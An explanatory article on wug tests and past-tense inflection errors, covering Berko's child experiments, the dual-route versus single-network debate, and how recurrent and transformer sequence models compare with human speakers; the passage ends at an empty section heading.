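# Wug tests and inflection errors in neural sequence models and language models

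## Inflection, invented words and kinds of error

In a wug test, a person or computer model must inflect an invented word. Inflection changes a word's form to express grammatical information such as number or tense, as when English speakers turn *dog* into *dogs* and *walk* into *walked*. Because the word is invented, its inflected form cannot come from memory. Jean Berko introduced the method in 1958, and linguists and psychologists have since used it to argue about whether speakers inflect words by rule, by analogy with words they know, or by both. Since 2018, researchers have also given the task to modern neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights.

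Much of the argument concerns the English past tense, where one very general pattern exists alongside a small and untidy set of exceptions.

### The English past tense

Most English verbs form their past tense with an ending spelled *-ed*. It has three pronunciations, depending on the last sound of the stem (the verb without its ending).

| Last sound of the stem | Sound of the ending | Examples |
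|---|---|---|
| t or d | /ɪd/, a short vowel and d | pat, patted; pad, padded |
| any other voiceless consonant, such as p, k, f or s | /t/ | sack, sacked |
| any other voiced sound, including every vowel | /d/ | sag, sagged; show, showed |

A sound is voiced if the vocal folds vibrate during it, as they do for *z* but not for *s*. *The Wug Test*, Hieber's plain-language guide to Berko's work, reduces the table to two steps. If the stem's last sound is very similar to the ending, a vowel goes between them; otherwise the ending matches the voicing of the sound before it. The same two steps give the plural its three forms, /s/ in *cats*, /z/ in *dogs* and /ɪz/ in *houses*. Linguists call such variants of one ending allomorphs.

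Some irregular verbs fall into families that share a vowel change, such as *sing/sang* and *ring/rang*, or *cling/clung* and *fling/flung*. Another family, which includes *cut* and *bet*, does not change at all. Sound is an imperfect guide to membership, since *swim* becomes *swam* but *trim* becomes *trimmed*. In suppletive forms, such as *go/went*, the past has nothing in common with the stem, so a learner has to memorize it. The families are the harder case, because a speaker might store each member separately and still notice what the members have in common.

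### Berko's experiment

A child may have memorized the plural *witches*, but giving *gutches* as the plural of *gutch*, a nonce word (one invented for a test), takes more than recalling a memorized form. Berko built the experiment in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958) on this contrast. She first examined the 1,000 most frequent words in first graders' vocabulary to see which inflections children of that age already used. She then made up nonce words that followed English rules for combining sounds.

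The test used 27 brightly coloured picture cards. The first showed one bird-like animal and then two. The experimenter pointed and said that this was a wug and that now there was another one, then left the child to complete the sentence "There are two ____." For the past tense, one card showed a man with a steaming pitcher on his head. The experimenter said that the man knew how to spow, that he was spowing and that he had done the same thing yesterday, and the child had to say what he did yesterday. A few cards used real words, including *glass*, *melt* and *ring*, for comparison. The session took ten to fifteen minutes.

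Berko tested 61 first graders in Brookline, Massachusetts, aged five and a half to seven, and a smaller group of preschoolers aged four to five, some of whom answered only half the items. She judged the children's answers against those of twelve adults, all college graduates. Where the adults disagreed, as they did over whether the plural of *heaf* was *heafs* or *heaves*, she accepted both answers. The table shows some of her results for the two groups of children combined.

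| Form required | Real or invented | Ending | Children correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| glasses | real | /ɪz/ | 91 |
| wugs | invented | /z/ | 91 |
| luns | invented | /z/ | 86 |
| kras | invented | /z/ | 79 |
| tasses | invented | /ɪz/ | 36 |
| nizzes | invented | /ɪz/ | 28 |
| melted | real | /ɪd/ | 73 |
| ricked | invented | /t/ | 73 |
| spowed | invented | /d/ | 52 |
| motted | invented | /ɪd/ | 33 |
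| rang | real | vowel change | 17 |

The pairs *glasses/tasses* and *melted/motted* show why invented words are needed to test whether children can extend a pattern to new words. Most of these children could not extend the extra vowel to a new word that differed from *glass* by a sound or two. From the real words alone, an observer would have concluded that they knew when to add it.

*Wug* is the best-known item, but *lun* and *kra* are better evidence that children know the plural rule. English does not allow a word to end in *g* followed by a voiceless *s*, so a child who adds any hissing sound to *wug* will produce /z/ anyway. After *lun* and *kra*, either /s/ or /z/ would make a possible English word, as in *hence* and *hens*. The children did slightly worse on these two items, but none chose /s/. Likewise, none chose /t/ for the past tense of *spow*.

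When the children failed, they mostly repeated the word unchanged, often with confidence. For example, 62% said "one tass, two tass". Berko inferred that for these children a final sibilant (a hissing or hushing sound such as *s*, *z* or *ch*) makes a word plural, so *tass* already qualifies. Hieber goes further, arguing that the children were checking the word against a template for plurals, whereas an adult rule would add an ending to a stem. The answers fit a template, but they also fit a rule that adds /s/ or /z/ except after a sibilant, which Berko also formulated.

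Adults and children formed the past tense of two invented verbs, *bing* and *gling*, differently. Six of the twelve adults (50%) said *bang* or *bung* for the first, and nine (75%) said *glang* or *glung* for the second, though the percentages are rough with so few people. Of the 86 children who saw these cards, one said *bang*, one said *glang* and two said *glanged*; the great majority added the regular ending. Berko attributed this to the children having no model to copy, since few of them knew even *rang*. When the experimenter corrected one child's *ringed* to *rang*, the child agreed that he had said *rang*, then repeated *ringed*.

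The adults' answers matter for later work because they show that irregular patterns can also be productive, meaning that speakers extend them to new words. The number of verbs that follow a pattern does not explain whether it is productive. About 19 English verbs, such as *cut*, stay the same in the past tense, yet no adult left *mot* unchanged. Only about ten verbs end in *-ing* as *sing* does, but nearly all of them change their vowel to give *-ang* or *-ung*. Verbs in *-t* are far less consistent (*pat/patted*, *pit/pitted*), and Berko thought this difference in consistency explained the adults' answers.

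### Three kinds of error

Researchers classify wrong past tenses by the kind of error. Overregularization gives an irregular word the regular ending, as in *throwed* for *threw*. Irregularization gives a regular or invented word an irregular form, as in *pang* for *pinged*. A blend combines the irregular change with the regular ending, as in *ated* for *ate*.

The boundary between overregularizations and blends needs some care. Kuczaj (1977), in *The Acquisition of Regular and Irregular Past Tense Forms*, distinguished *goed*, an overregularization in which the child adds the ending to the stem, from *wented*, a blend in which the child adds it to a form that is already past. Xu and Pinker (1995), in *Weird past tense forms*, made a similar distinction between *brang* and *branged*, and counted doubled endings such as *walkeded* separately.

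Each kind of error suggests a different cause. Overregularizations seem to occur when a child fails to retrieve a word's irregular form and applies the regular rule instead. *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992) describes them as seemingly "paradigmatic of rule use", although they made up a median of only 2.5% of children's irregular past tense forms. Blends suggest that two patterns were applied to the same word at once. A model could therefore match children's overall error rate and still not resemble them, if it made kinds of errors that children rarely make.

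Errors are less clearly defined for invented words. No dictionary gives the past tense of *gling*, and *glang* is by definition an irregularization, even though nine out of twelve adults preferred an irregular form. The only standard is what speakers do, so a model errs on an invented word when its answers differ from theirs. To measure that difference, researchers have to turn people's answers into numbers.

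### Counting words: types and tokens

Which inflection pattern is more common in a learner's experience depends on whether one counts every use of a verb (tokens) or only different verbs (types). Suppose a child hears ten past tense verbs in a morning: *went* four times, *said* three times, and *walked*, *jumped* and *played* once each. The irregular pattern has a token frequency of seven but a type frequency of two, because only two different irregular verbs occurred. The regular pattern has a token frequency and a type frequency of three, so it is less common than the irregular pattern by tokens but more common by types.

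Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, used a list of 4,039 English verb types, of which 168, or about 4%, were irregular. Many of these irregular verbs are among the most common in the language, so a researcher training a model must decide whether each verb appears in the training data once or in proportion to its use. Kirov and Cotterell counted each verb once, citing psycholinguistic evidence that people generalize sound patterns from word types, regardless of how often each word occurs. Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, did the same, and noted modelling results in which token frequency has no effect or a much reduced one.

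### Scoring a wug test

Experimenters score people's answers in two ways. The production probability of a form is the share of speakers who produce it without prompting. An acceptability rating is the average score, on a fixed scale, that speakers give to a form the experimenter proposes. Corkery and colleagues describe an experiment by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes that collected both. For the nonce verb *scride*, participants first produced their own past tense and then rated *scrided*, *scrode* and *scrid*.

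The data in the next table are invented. Ten speakers give the past tense of four nonce verbs, then rate the irregular form of each from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). The last column shows the probability that an imaginary model assigns to that form.

| Verb | Regular form | Irregular form | Other | Mean rating of irregular | Model's probability of irregular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gring | gringed: 4 | grung: 5 | 1 | 5.6 | 0.0200 |
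| drize | drized: 7 | droze: 3 | 0 | 4.9 | 0.0010 |
| preed | preeded: 8 | pred: 1 | 1 | 4.1 | 0.0040 |
| bafe | bafed: 10 | bofe: 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.0001 |

Five of the ten speakers said *grung*, so its production probability is 0.5. The probability is 0.3 for *droze*, 0.1 for *pred* and 0 for *bofe*. Ratings can show differences that are not visible in production probabilities. Only one speaker said *pred*, but if its ten ratings were 5, 4, 4, 3, 5, 4, 4, 3, 5 and 4, the mean would be 4.1, and speakers who would not have chosen the form would evidently still find it acceptable.

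To compare the model with the speakers, researchers usually compute a correlation across verbs. Spearman's rho, a rank correlation, uses only the order of the items. It runs from 1, when the two orders are identical, through 0, when they are unrelated, to −1, when one reverses the other. If there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. The speakers rank the irregular forms *grung*, *droze*, *pred*, *bofe*. The model ranks them *grung*, *pred*, *droze*, *bofe*. Two forms are each one place out, so Σd² is 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

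The model in this example gives *grung* a probability of 2%, whereas half the speakers said it, but the size of that gap does not affect rho. Kirov and Cotterell chose the rank measure because they saw no reason to expect a linear relationship between the two sets of numbers. A linear correlation (Pearson's r) measures how close the points lie to a straight line, so it depends on the spacing between values as well as their order. The table also shows a weakness of the rank measure, since a difference of 0.003 between two tiny probabilities lowered rho from 1 to 0.8.

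Researchers also compute the correlation separately for regular and irregular forms. Corkery and colleagues explain that people nearly always favour the regular form, so pooling the two would make a crude baseline look good. On the invented table, a baseline that gives every regular form 1 and every irregular form 0 reaches a linear correlation of 0.77 with the speakers, but it cannot rank *grung* above *bofe*.

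### From errors to mechanisms

One question these measures help answer is whether models err as people do, both in the kinds of error they make and in their answers to particular nonce words. The evidence so far is mixed. Sabatelli (2026), in *The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning*, reports networks that partly learn the exceptions, slip back towards the regular pattern and then recover, much as children go from *went* to *goed* and back. But *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compares models with 107 Spanish speakers and finds that none of the models generalizes as the speakers do, even though they learn the irregular pattern. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) concludes from earlier work that models differ from people in ways that vary with the language, the class of word and the training.

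The other question is whether any resemblance would show that a model contains a rule-like component, meaning a part that applies one change to any word of a category, regardless of its similarity to known words. Kirov and Cotterell set this question aside because, they argued, any system that learns systematic patterns may be called rule-governed. The question is meaningful under the stricter definition, but human data do not settle whether even humans have such a component. Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, found that people's ratings of regular forms also depend on the sound of the stem, which a single rule for all regular verbs cannot explain. They still concluded that speakers use rules, but many rather than one.

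Some recent work therefore examines the model's internal workings as well as its answers. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) studies the choice between *a* and *an* by giving a language model invented tokens, the units in which the model reads text. These tokens differ only along the direction in the model's internal representation that encodes the relevant sound. If the model's choice of article changes along that direction, memorized preferences for familiar words cannot explain it.

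## The view that rules and memory are separate

The dual-route account holds that people make regular forms with a rule and retrieve irregular forms from memory. If memory supplies a past tense, that form blocks the rule; otherwise the rule applies. Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, trained a neural network to turn verb stems into past tenses and concluded that a child need not work out any rule. They compared grammar to a honeycomb, whose regular shape can be described by a rule but comes from balls of wax pressing on one another, with no rule stored in the wax. Pinker and Prince (1988), in *On Language and Connectionism*, argued for the dual-route account in a detailed critique of this network, which had neither an explicit rule nor a list of exceptions.

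### The 1986 network

The network has 460 input units for the stem, 460 output units for the past tense, and a weighted connection from every input unit to every output unit. Each unit is either on or off, so the network represents a word as a set of units that are on. A set has no order, so units that each stood for a single sound could not distinguish *pat*, *tap* and *apt*, which differ only in the order of their sounds.

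Rumelhart and McClelland avoided this problem by describing each sound together with its two neighbours. With # marking the edge of a word, *cat* becomes the triples #ka, kat and at#. They called these triples Wickelphones, after Wickelgren, who had proposed them in 1969. English would need more than 40,000 Wickelphones, and the network would need about two billion connections, so they broke each Wickelphone down into 16 triples of phonetic features. For example, one unit that comes on for *came*, and for many other words, stands for a vowel between two consonants that interrupt the flow of air through the mouth. They also switched on most of the units for similar features, so that what the network learned about one word would apply to similar words.

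To produce a past tense, each output unit adds up the weights from the input units that are on. If the total is *net*, the unit comes on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net − θ)/T)),

where θ is the unit's threshold and T sets how much chance affects the result. In a small demonstration network with T = 15 and θ = 0, three active input units with weights of 15 give a total of 45, so the exponent is −3 and p is about 0.95.

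During training, a program compares each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit is off and should be on, the program raises the weights from the active input units by 1 and lowers the threshold by 1. If the unit is on and should be off, the program does the opposite. Rumelhart and McClelland trained the network on ten very frequent verbs and then added 410 more. This schedule later became part of a dispute over whether the network learns irregular verbs as children do. After about 200 passes, one set of weights produced *looked* from *look*, *sang* from *sing* and *went* from *go*. Every verb in training adjusts the same connections, so no weight belongs to a single verb or rule.

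The network's output is a set of active features, which almost never corresponds exactly to a word. For verbs in the training set, Rumelhart and McClelland therefore listed plausible answers by hand, such as *gave*, *give*, *gived* and *gaved* for *give*, and measured how well each accounted for the active features. For 86 rarer verbs that the network had never seen, a program searched the strings of fewer than 20 sounds that it could build from triples in the verb list. Kirov and Cotterell describe the hand-picked candidates as the general method for test verbs, and so does *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection* (Wiemerslage, Dudy and Kann, 2022), but the original chapter used them only for trained verbs. The difference matters because the network's strangest errors came from the program's search.

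### What the code loses

Oykangand, an Australian language, has the words *algal* ("straight") and *algalgal* ("ramrod straight"). Pinker and Prince used this pair to show that the code can represent two different words identically.

| Word | Triples in order | Triples the network can register |
|---|---|---|
| algal | #al, alg, lga, gal, al# | #al, alg, lga, gal, al# |
| algalgal | #al, alg, lga, gal, alg, lga, gal, al# | #al, alg, lga, gal, al# |

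The longer word repeats three triples, but a unit that is already on cannot record a second occurrence. Since both words have the same code, no setting of the weights could give them different outputs. The same problem arises for other pairs, because many languages form words by doubling all or part of a stem.

The code also hides similarities between words. *Slit* and *silt* share no triples, although they contain the same four sounds and English speakers once changed *brid* to *bird* by swapping two adjacent sounds in the same way. The network could also learn to reverse every word as easily as to leave it unchanged, although no known language forms words by reversal.

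Rumelhart and McClelland had claimed only that the code was sufficient for the 500 most frequent English verbs, and other modellers soon replaced it. The networks of Kim Plunkett and Virginia Marchman, which Kirov and Cotterell include in their survey, have separate units for each position in the word, so they preserve the order of the sounds. This required a fixed word length, and Plunkett and Marchman also used an artificial vocabulary. The *algal* example is therefore a decisive objection to sets of triples, but not to networks that represent order in another way.

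### Errors on new verbs

Of the 86 unseen verbs, 72 were regular. The table shows some of the network's responses to them. A form counted as a response if its strength exceeded 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Verb | Responses | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| type | typeded | regular ending added twice |
| slip | slept | irregularization |
| sip | sipped, sept | irregularization alongside the correct form |
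| hug | hug | no change |
| mail | mailed, membled | bizarre form alongside the correct one |
| jump | none | no response |

The correct form was the only response above the threshold for 48 of the 72 verbs, or 67%. Kirov and Cotterell give this as the network's success rate on English verb stems, but it covers only regular verbs the network had never seen. It also excludes 12 verbs for which the network produced the correct form alongside a wrong one. Including them raises the figure to 60 of 72, or 83%.

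Pinker and Prince gave more weight to the kind of error. They judged that the network got 20 of the 72 verbs wrong in ways one would not expect of people. The network gave no response to six verbs, including *jump* and *pump*, although these do not resemble irregular verbs and would give an English speaker no reason to hesitate. Pinker and Prince attributed this to the network's lack of a variable that can stand for any stem. The network learns which features of stems go with which features of past tenses, so a new verb's combination of features may not activate any answer strongly. A rule that adds an ending to a stem applies regardless of the stem's features.

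They left open the possibility that a network could inflect verbs properly. A network might carry out a rule, much as circuits carry out a computer program. In that case, its success would support the dual-route account's claim that speakers have a rule.

Rumelhart and McClelland defended the network by pointing out that Berko's children gave the regular past tense of her invented verbs only 51% of the time, so its failures seemed no worse than those of speakers with comparable experience. They also expected people to double an ending occasionally, and suggested that extra connections among the output units could filter out forms like *membled*. However, the comparison with Berko's children is too favourable to the network, because the children who failed mostly repeated the word unchanged, whereas the network doubled the ending of seven verbs.

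Plunkett and Marchman suggested that training might have stopped before the weights had settled, in which case some of the errors came from how the original simulation was run. But later networks did not immediately do better than symbolic programs. Ling (1994), in *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs*, compared several of them with a program that learns a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input, and the program did much better on unseen verbs. This favours explicit symbols over the networks of the time, but a decision tree does not need one mechanism for regular verbs and another for irregular ones.

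The two accounts differ more directly over blends such as *ated*. In the network, the irregular vowel change and the regular ending can be active at once. In the dual-route account, retrieving *ate* blocks the rule, so a child who says *ated* has presumably mistaken *ate* for a stem. From their explanation, Rumelhart and McClelland predicted that blends would be more common for verbs like *sing*, whose irregular past leaves the last sound alone, than for verbs like *sleep*, whose irregular past already changes the end of the word. They knew of no data that tested this prediction.

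Kirov and Cotterell add that the network frequently irregularized regular verbs, as in *ping/pang*. The published results for unseen regular verbs are less dramatic, with four responses that follow the *sleep/slept* pattern. Pinker and Prince still found these responses revealing, because the network produced a rare vowel change with high confidence before it had fully learned the regular ending, even though it had been trained on hundreds of verbs with that ending.

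### Sound rules that inflections share

English speakers choose among /t/, /d/ and /ɪd/ in the past tense, in participles (*was kicked*, *was slugged*, *was patted*) and in adjectives formed from nouns (*hooked*, *long-nosed*, *one-handed*). They make a parallel choice in plurals, in verb forms such as *hits* and *chooses*, and in possessives such as *Pat's* and *George's*. The same restriction on voicing applies to words without any ending. *Act* and *box*, for example, end in two voiceless consonants, and no English word ends in a mixed pair such as *kz*.

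Pinker and Prince explained all of this with one basic form for each ending, /d/ or /z/, and the two steps described earlier, inserting a vowel and matching the voicing. They treated both steps as sound rules of English as a whole. The voicing rule has no effect after vowels or after sounds such as *l* and *n*.

| Stem and ending | After vowel insertion | After voicing |
|---|---|---|
| pit + /d/ | pit + /ɪd/ | pit + /ɪd/ |
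| rip + /d/ | rip + /d/ | rip + /t/ |
| tow + /d/ | tow + /d/ | tow + /d/ |
| pass + /z/ | pass + /ɪz/ | pass + /ɪz/ |
| pit + /z/ | pit + /z/ | pit + /s/ |

The vowel has to be inserted before the voicing rule applies. Otherwise, the two consonants in *pitted* would still be adjacent, and the voicing rule would turn the ending into /t/.

The 1986 network learns only the past tense, so what it learns about voicing cannot carry over to the plural or the possessive. A separate network for each inflection would have to learn the pattern from scratch. By Pinker and Prince's count, children would then learn the same pattern about eleven times, and nothing would explain why all the versions match.

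One reply was to train a single network on several inflections instead of a separate network for each. Kirov and Cotterell describe how Brian MacWhinney and Jared Leinbach did this in 1991 by adding input units that indicate which form the network should produce. The inflections then share many of the same weights, so learning one can help with another. This does not by itself show that the network applies one voicing rule to all of them, or explain why words without endings, such as *act*, follow the same pattern.

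### Words that sound alike

The 1986 network receives only the sounds of a stem, so it cannot distinguish verbs that sound the same but have different past tenses. *Ring* becomes *rang*, while *wring* becomes *wrung*. *Lie* becomes *lied* when it means to say something untrue and *lay* when it means to recline. Pinker and Prince concluded that an irregular past tense is stored in memory with a particular word, and that sound alone cannot determine it.

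The best evidence for this view comes from verbs formed from nouns. In baseball, a batter *flied out* if a fielder caught the high ball he hit, even though the ordinary past tense of *fly* is *flew*. Similarly, an army *ringed* a city, not *rang*, and a hockey player *high-sticked* an opponent, not *high-stuck*. On the dual-route account, these verbs come from the nouns *fly*, *ring* and *stick*. A noun has no past tense, so the new verb has no irregular form to inherit, and the rule applies. Names also lose irregular forms, which is why Toronto's hockey team is the Maple Leafs.

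The linguist George Lakoff instead proposed that an irregular form attaches only to the central meaning of a word. Pinker and Prince replied that verbs such as *come*, *go* and *set* keep their irregular past tenses in every idiom, even when the idiom's meaning is far from the verb's usual one. *Forget* and *understand* also form their past tenses like *get* and *stand*, although their meanings have little to do with those verbs.

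Several later networks took meanings as input, which in principle lets them distinguish words that sound alike, such as *ring* and *wring*. As Kirov and Cotterell point out, these networks usually gave each word's meaning its own unit. Such a network could memorize the past tense of a word in its training data but could not inflect a new word, as a wug test requires.

### What memory explains and what a rule predicts

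If speakers must memorize irregular forms, the ones that survive should be easy to remember. Pinker and Prince observe that the most frequent English verbs are irregular, and that many rarer irregular verbs belong to families such as *blow*, *grow* and *throw*. They cite experiments by the psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis, in which people memorized the members of an artificial category more easily when the members resembled one another. Regular verbs do not need such families, because speakers can compute their past tenses.

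Supporters of a single mechanism questioned whether regular and irregular verbs are so distinct. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) describe the past tense as quasiregular, meaning that irregular forms depart from its main pattern to different degrees. Unlike *went*, *kept* retains most of its stem and ends in the /t/ that a regular verb ending in *p* would take. A single network can use that overlap when it learns *kept*, but a memory that stores whole words cannot, so the dual-route account needs another explanation for why so many irregular forms look partly regular.

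The account predicts that speakers will add the regular ending to odd-sounding words as readily as to familiar-sounding ones. In an example from the linguist Morris Halle, English speakers who pronounce *Bach* with its German final consonant know that the past tense of a verb *to Bach* would end in /t/, although no ordinary English word contains that consonant. The example also supports a rule that operates on sound features, because speakers must recognize the new consonant as voiceless to choose /t/. Any model that lacks such features will fail on this example.

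If rules and memory are separate, rare regular and irregular verbs should behave differently. The past tense of *forgo* must be *forwent*, but Pinker and Prince found it almost unusable, even though *forgo* itself is acceptable. They found no such difference for rare regular verbs such as *fleer* and *prescind*. On their account, an irregular past tense is stored separately from its stem, so it can become unfamiliar while the stem remains in use. A regular past tense is available whenever its stem is. These acceptability judgments are largely their own, so they show what the theory predicts better than they show how most speakers behave.

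If rules and memory are separate, names and verbs formed from nouns should take the regular ending even if they sound like irregular words. The default also does not have to be the most common pattern, a claim that later researchers tested on the German plural *-s*. The view also implies that brain damage could impair one mechanism and spare the other, though researchers dispute whether the evidence from patients shows this.

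### Prasada and Pinker's invented verbs

Prasada and Pinker (1993), in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, tested the prediction about odd-sounding words. They gave people invented verbs that resembled existing verbs to varying degrees, and examined the past tenses people produced and how highly they rated them. *Spling* is close to *cling* and *fling*, while *nist* is far from the irregular verbs with the same vowel change. Among the verbs meant to test the regular ending, *plip* sounds like an ordinary English word and *ploamph* does not.

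| Past tense | Verb resembles known verbs | Verb does not resemble them |
|---|---|---|
| irregular | splung: people readily accept it | nust: people do not readily accept it |
| regular | plipped: people reliably produce it and rate it highly | ploamphed: people reliably produce it and rate it highly |

Someone who dislikes *ploamphed* may simply dislike *ploamph*, so Prasada and Pinker considered each past tense relative to the naturalness of its stem. Suppose people rated *plip* and *plipped* 6 out of 7, but *ploamph* and *ploamphed* only 3. The past tenses would differ by three points, but adding the ending would have made neither word worse. In the actual experiment, people likewise gave the regular past tenses of odd-sounding verbs no extra penalty relative to their stems.

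The result for irregular forms implies that the memory route is more than a list of known verbs. *Spling* would not be on such a list, so the route must also be able to extend a pattern to similar words. This brings it closer to the kind of mechanism that Rumelhart and McClelland had proposed for all verbs. The two accounts still differ on whether regular forms also depend on similarity.

Prasada and Pinker found that, unlike the people in the experiment, the 1986 network was strongly affected by a verb's similarity to those in its training set when producing regular endings as well as irregular forms. This is good evidence against that network, but its weakness on unfamiliar verbs was already known, and a better network might depend less on similarity. The human result is also less secure than the contrast suggests, because it rests on finding no effect of similarity on regular forms, and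 Albright and Hayes later found that people's ratings of regular past tenses do vary with the sound of the stem.

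## The view that one network handles both

The single-route account holds that one mechanism produces both regular and irregular forms. The original argument for it rested on the 1986 network, whose failures later became the main argument against it. In 2012, Seidenberg and Plaut found it unclear who had won the debate. Kirov and Cotterell reopened it in 2018 by training an encoder-decoder on the English past tense. This kind of network, developed for machine translation, reads one sequence of symbols and writes another. It has no list of exceptions, no rule for regular forms and no built-in knowledge of which sounds are alike.

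### How an encoder-decoder inflects a verb

Suppose the network has to produce the past tense of *sling*. Its input is the four sounds s, l, ɪ (the vowel of *sit*) and ŋ (the last sound of *sing*).

The encoder replaces each sound with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents that sound in every word. It then processes the word in both directions and computes a hidden state, another list of numbers, at each sound. Each hidden state depends on the current sound and the state computed before it, so the state for ɪ in *sling* differs from the state for ɪ in *slip*. Networks that carry information from step to step are called recurrent.

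The decoder writes the past tense one symbol at a time. Before each symbol, a mechanism called attention gives every encoder state a weight and adds up the weighted states. For example, before the vowel, the weights for s, l, ɪ and ŋ might be 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.25. If the first number in each of the four states is 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8, the first number in the sum is

0.05 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.4 + 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.79.

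The decoder therefore has information about the final ŋ when it produces the vowel. It needs this information because *sling* and *slip* have different past tenses. According to *Computational Morphology with Neural Network Approaches* (2021), attention means the encoder no longer has to compress the whole word into one list of numbers.

The decoder uses this sum and its own hidden state to compute a score for every possible next symbol. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose ʌ (the vowel of *cut*) scores 3.0, ɪ scores 2.7, æ (the vowel of *cat*) scores 0.6, and the other scores are too low to matter. The three powers are about 20.1, 14.9 and 1.8, so the probabilities are about 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05.

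The decoder continues until it writes a symbol that marks the end of the word. The probability of a complete form y, given a stem x, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(end | y, x).

With invented numbers, three possible past tenses of *sling* compare as follows.

| Form | Probability of each symbol in turn | Product |
|---|---|---|
| slung | s 0.99, l 0.98, ʌ 0.55, ŋ 0.97, end 0.95 | 0.492 |
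| slinged | s 0.99, l 0.98, ɪ 0.40, ŋ 0.99, d 0.96, end 0.99 | 0.365 |
| slunged | s 0.99, l 0.98, ʌ 0.55, ŋ 0.97, d 0.03, end 0.99 | 0.015 |

An encoder-decoder is unlikely to produce the blend *slunged* because each choice depends on the symbols already written, and the network has learned to stop after *slung*. The 1986 network could easily produce a vowel change and a regular ending together. In an encoder-decoder, the vowel change can make the regular ending unlikely, much as a remembered form blocks the rule in the dual-route account. The network has to learn this from examples, since the design does not guarantee it.

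Training adjusts the embeddings and all the other weights to make the correct past tenses more probable. Kirov and Cotterell trained their network for 100 passes through the data. They found its answer for each verb with beam search, which kept the 12 most probable partial forms at each step and did not require anyone to list plausible answers by hand.

The basic idea predates 2018. According to Kirov and Cotterell, Gert Westermann and Rainer Goebel built a similar recurrent network for German participles in 1995. Although it had a separate memory for irregular verbs, the network failed to learn some of the verbs in its training data, including *sein/gewesen* ("be/been"). Early recurrent networks were hard to train. Kirov and Cotterell used a later type, the long short-term memory network, designed to overcome that difficulty.

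### Transformers

Many newer studies use transformers, which are encoder-decoders without recurrence. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026), for example, tests two transformers on the Japanese past tense.

A transformer processes all the sounds of *sling* at once. In each encoder layer, self-attention updates the representation of every sound using a weighted mixture of the representations of all the sounds in the word. Self-attention alone ignores order and would make *slit* and *silt* indistinguishable, so the transformer also adds a code for each sound's position. The decoder still writes one symbol at a time, and the probability of a form is still the product of its symbols' probabilities, each conditioned on the input and the preceding symbols.

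Transformers initially did worse than recurrent networks at inflection. Wu, Cotterell and Hulden (2020), in *Applying the Transformer to Character-level Transduction*, attributed this largely to batch size, the number of examples a network processes before it adjusts its weights. Their recurrent baseline used batches of 20, and the transformer overtook it only with batches of at least 128. With batches of 400, the transformer averaged 95.6% accuracy across 52 languages, compared with 94.8% for the baseline. The improvement did not come from any particular kind of inflection, such as vowel changes, and it shrank as words became longer.

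### The experiment with 4,039 verbs

Kirov and Cotterell took their 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular, from CELEX, a database of words and their pronunciations. They randomly assigned 80% of the verbs to a training set, 10% to a development set for checking the network's progress, and 10% to a test set. Each verb appeared only once across the three sets. For comparison, they also ran Albright and Hayes's minimal generalization learner, a program that learns many rules of differing scope and scores each by its reliability.

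The table shows the percentage of past tenses that each system got right. The joint network also learned three other inflections.

| Verbs | Past-tense network | Joint network | Minimal generalization learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, training | 99.8 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| Irregular, training | 97.6 | 99.2 | 0.0 |
| Regular, test | 98.9 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Irregular, development | 53.3 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
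| Irregular, test | 28.6 | 28.6 | 0.0 |
| All, test | 95.1 | 95.1 | 94.5 |

The scores for all test verbs are a poor guide, because adding the regular ending to every verb would score about 94.5%. More importantly, one set of weights stored nearly all the irregular verbs in training and also extended the regular ending to almost every new regular verb. The 1986 network had stored nearly all the irregular verbs in a much smaller list, but it had not extended the regular ending to new verbs as consistently.

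The 28.6% for new irregular verbs is less certain. The rule learner got every regular test verb right and every irregular one wrong, so its overall score implies that only about 22 of roughly 400 test verbs were irregular. One verb therefore changes the percentage by about five points. Kirov and Cotterell name five irregular verbs that the network got right, and three of them (*retell*, *partake* and *withdraw*) are prefixed versions of verbs in the training set. The other two are *sling*, which resembles *cling* and *fling*, and *forsake*, which resembles *take*.

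Ma and Gao (2022), in *How do we get there?*, trained transformers on the same verb list and got much lower scores on irregular verbs. They tested 20 irregular verbs, two or three from each of seven classes. When each verb counted once in training, the transformers got at most 4% of these right, compared with at least 95% of the new regular verbs. The score for irregular verbs rose to as much as 22% when Ma and Gao repeated irregular verbs in proportion to their use but included each regular verb only once. They also found inconsistent labels in the original data. After checking each verb in a dictionary, they counted 150 irregular verbs and another 32, such as *knit*, with both regular and irregular past tenses.

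A low score on new irregular verbs doesn't necessarily make a network a poor model of human speakers. Kirov and Cotterell point out that people also tend to treat unfamiliar verbs as regular, because they can't know that a verb is an exception.

The accuracy figures are hard to use against the dual-route account. A perfect dual-route system would store the irregular verbs from training and add the regular ending to nearly everything else. It would score 100% on irregular verbs in training, 100% on new regular verbs and close to zero on new irregular ones. The encoder-decoder's scores are close to these, so they show that a network can do the task but not that people do it the same way. Kirov and Cotterell therefore also examined the network's errors and its answers to nonce verbs, which correlated moderately with people's answers.

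### Training on four inflections together

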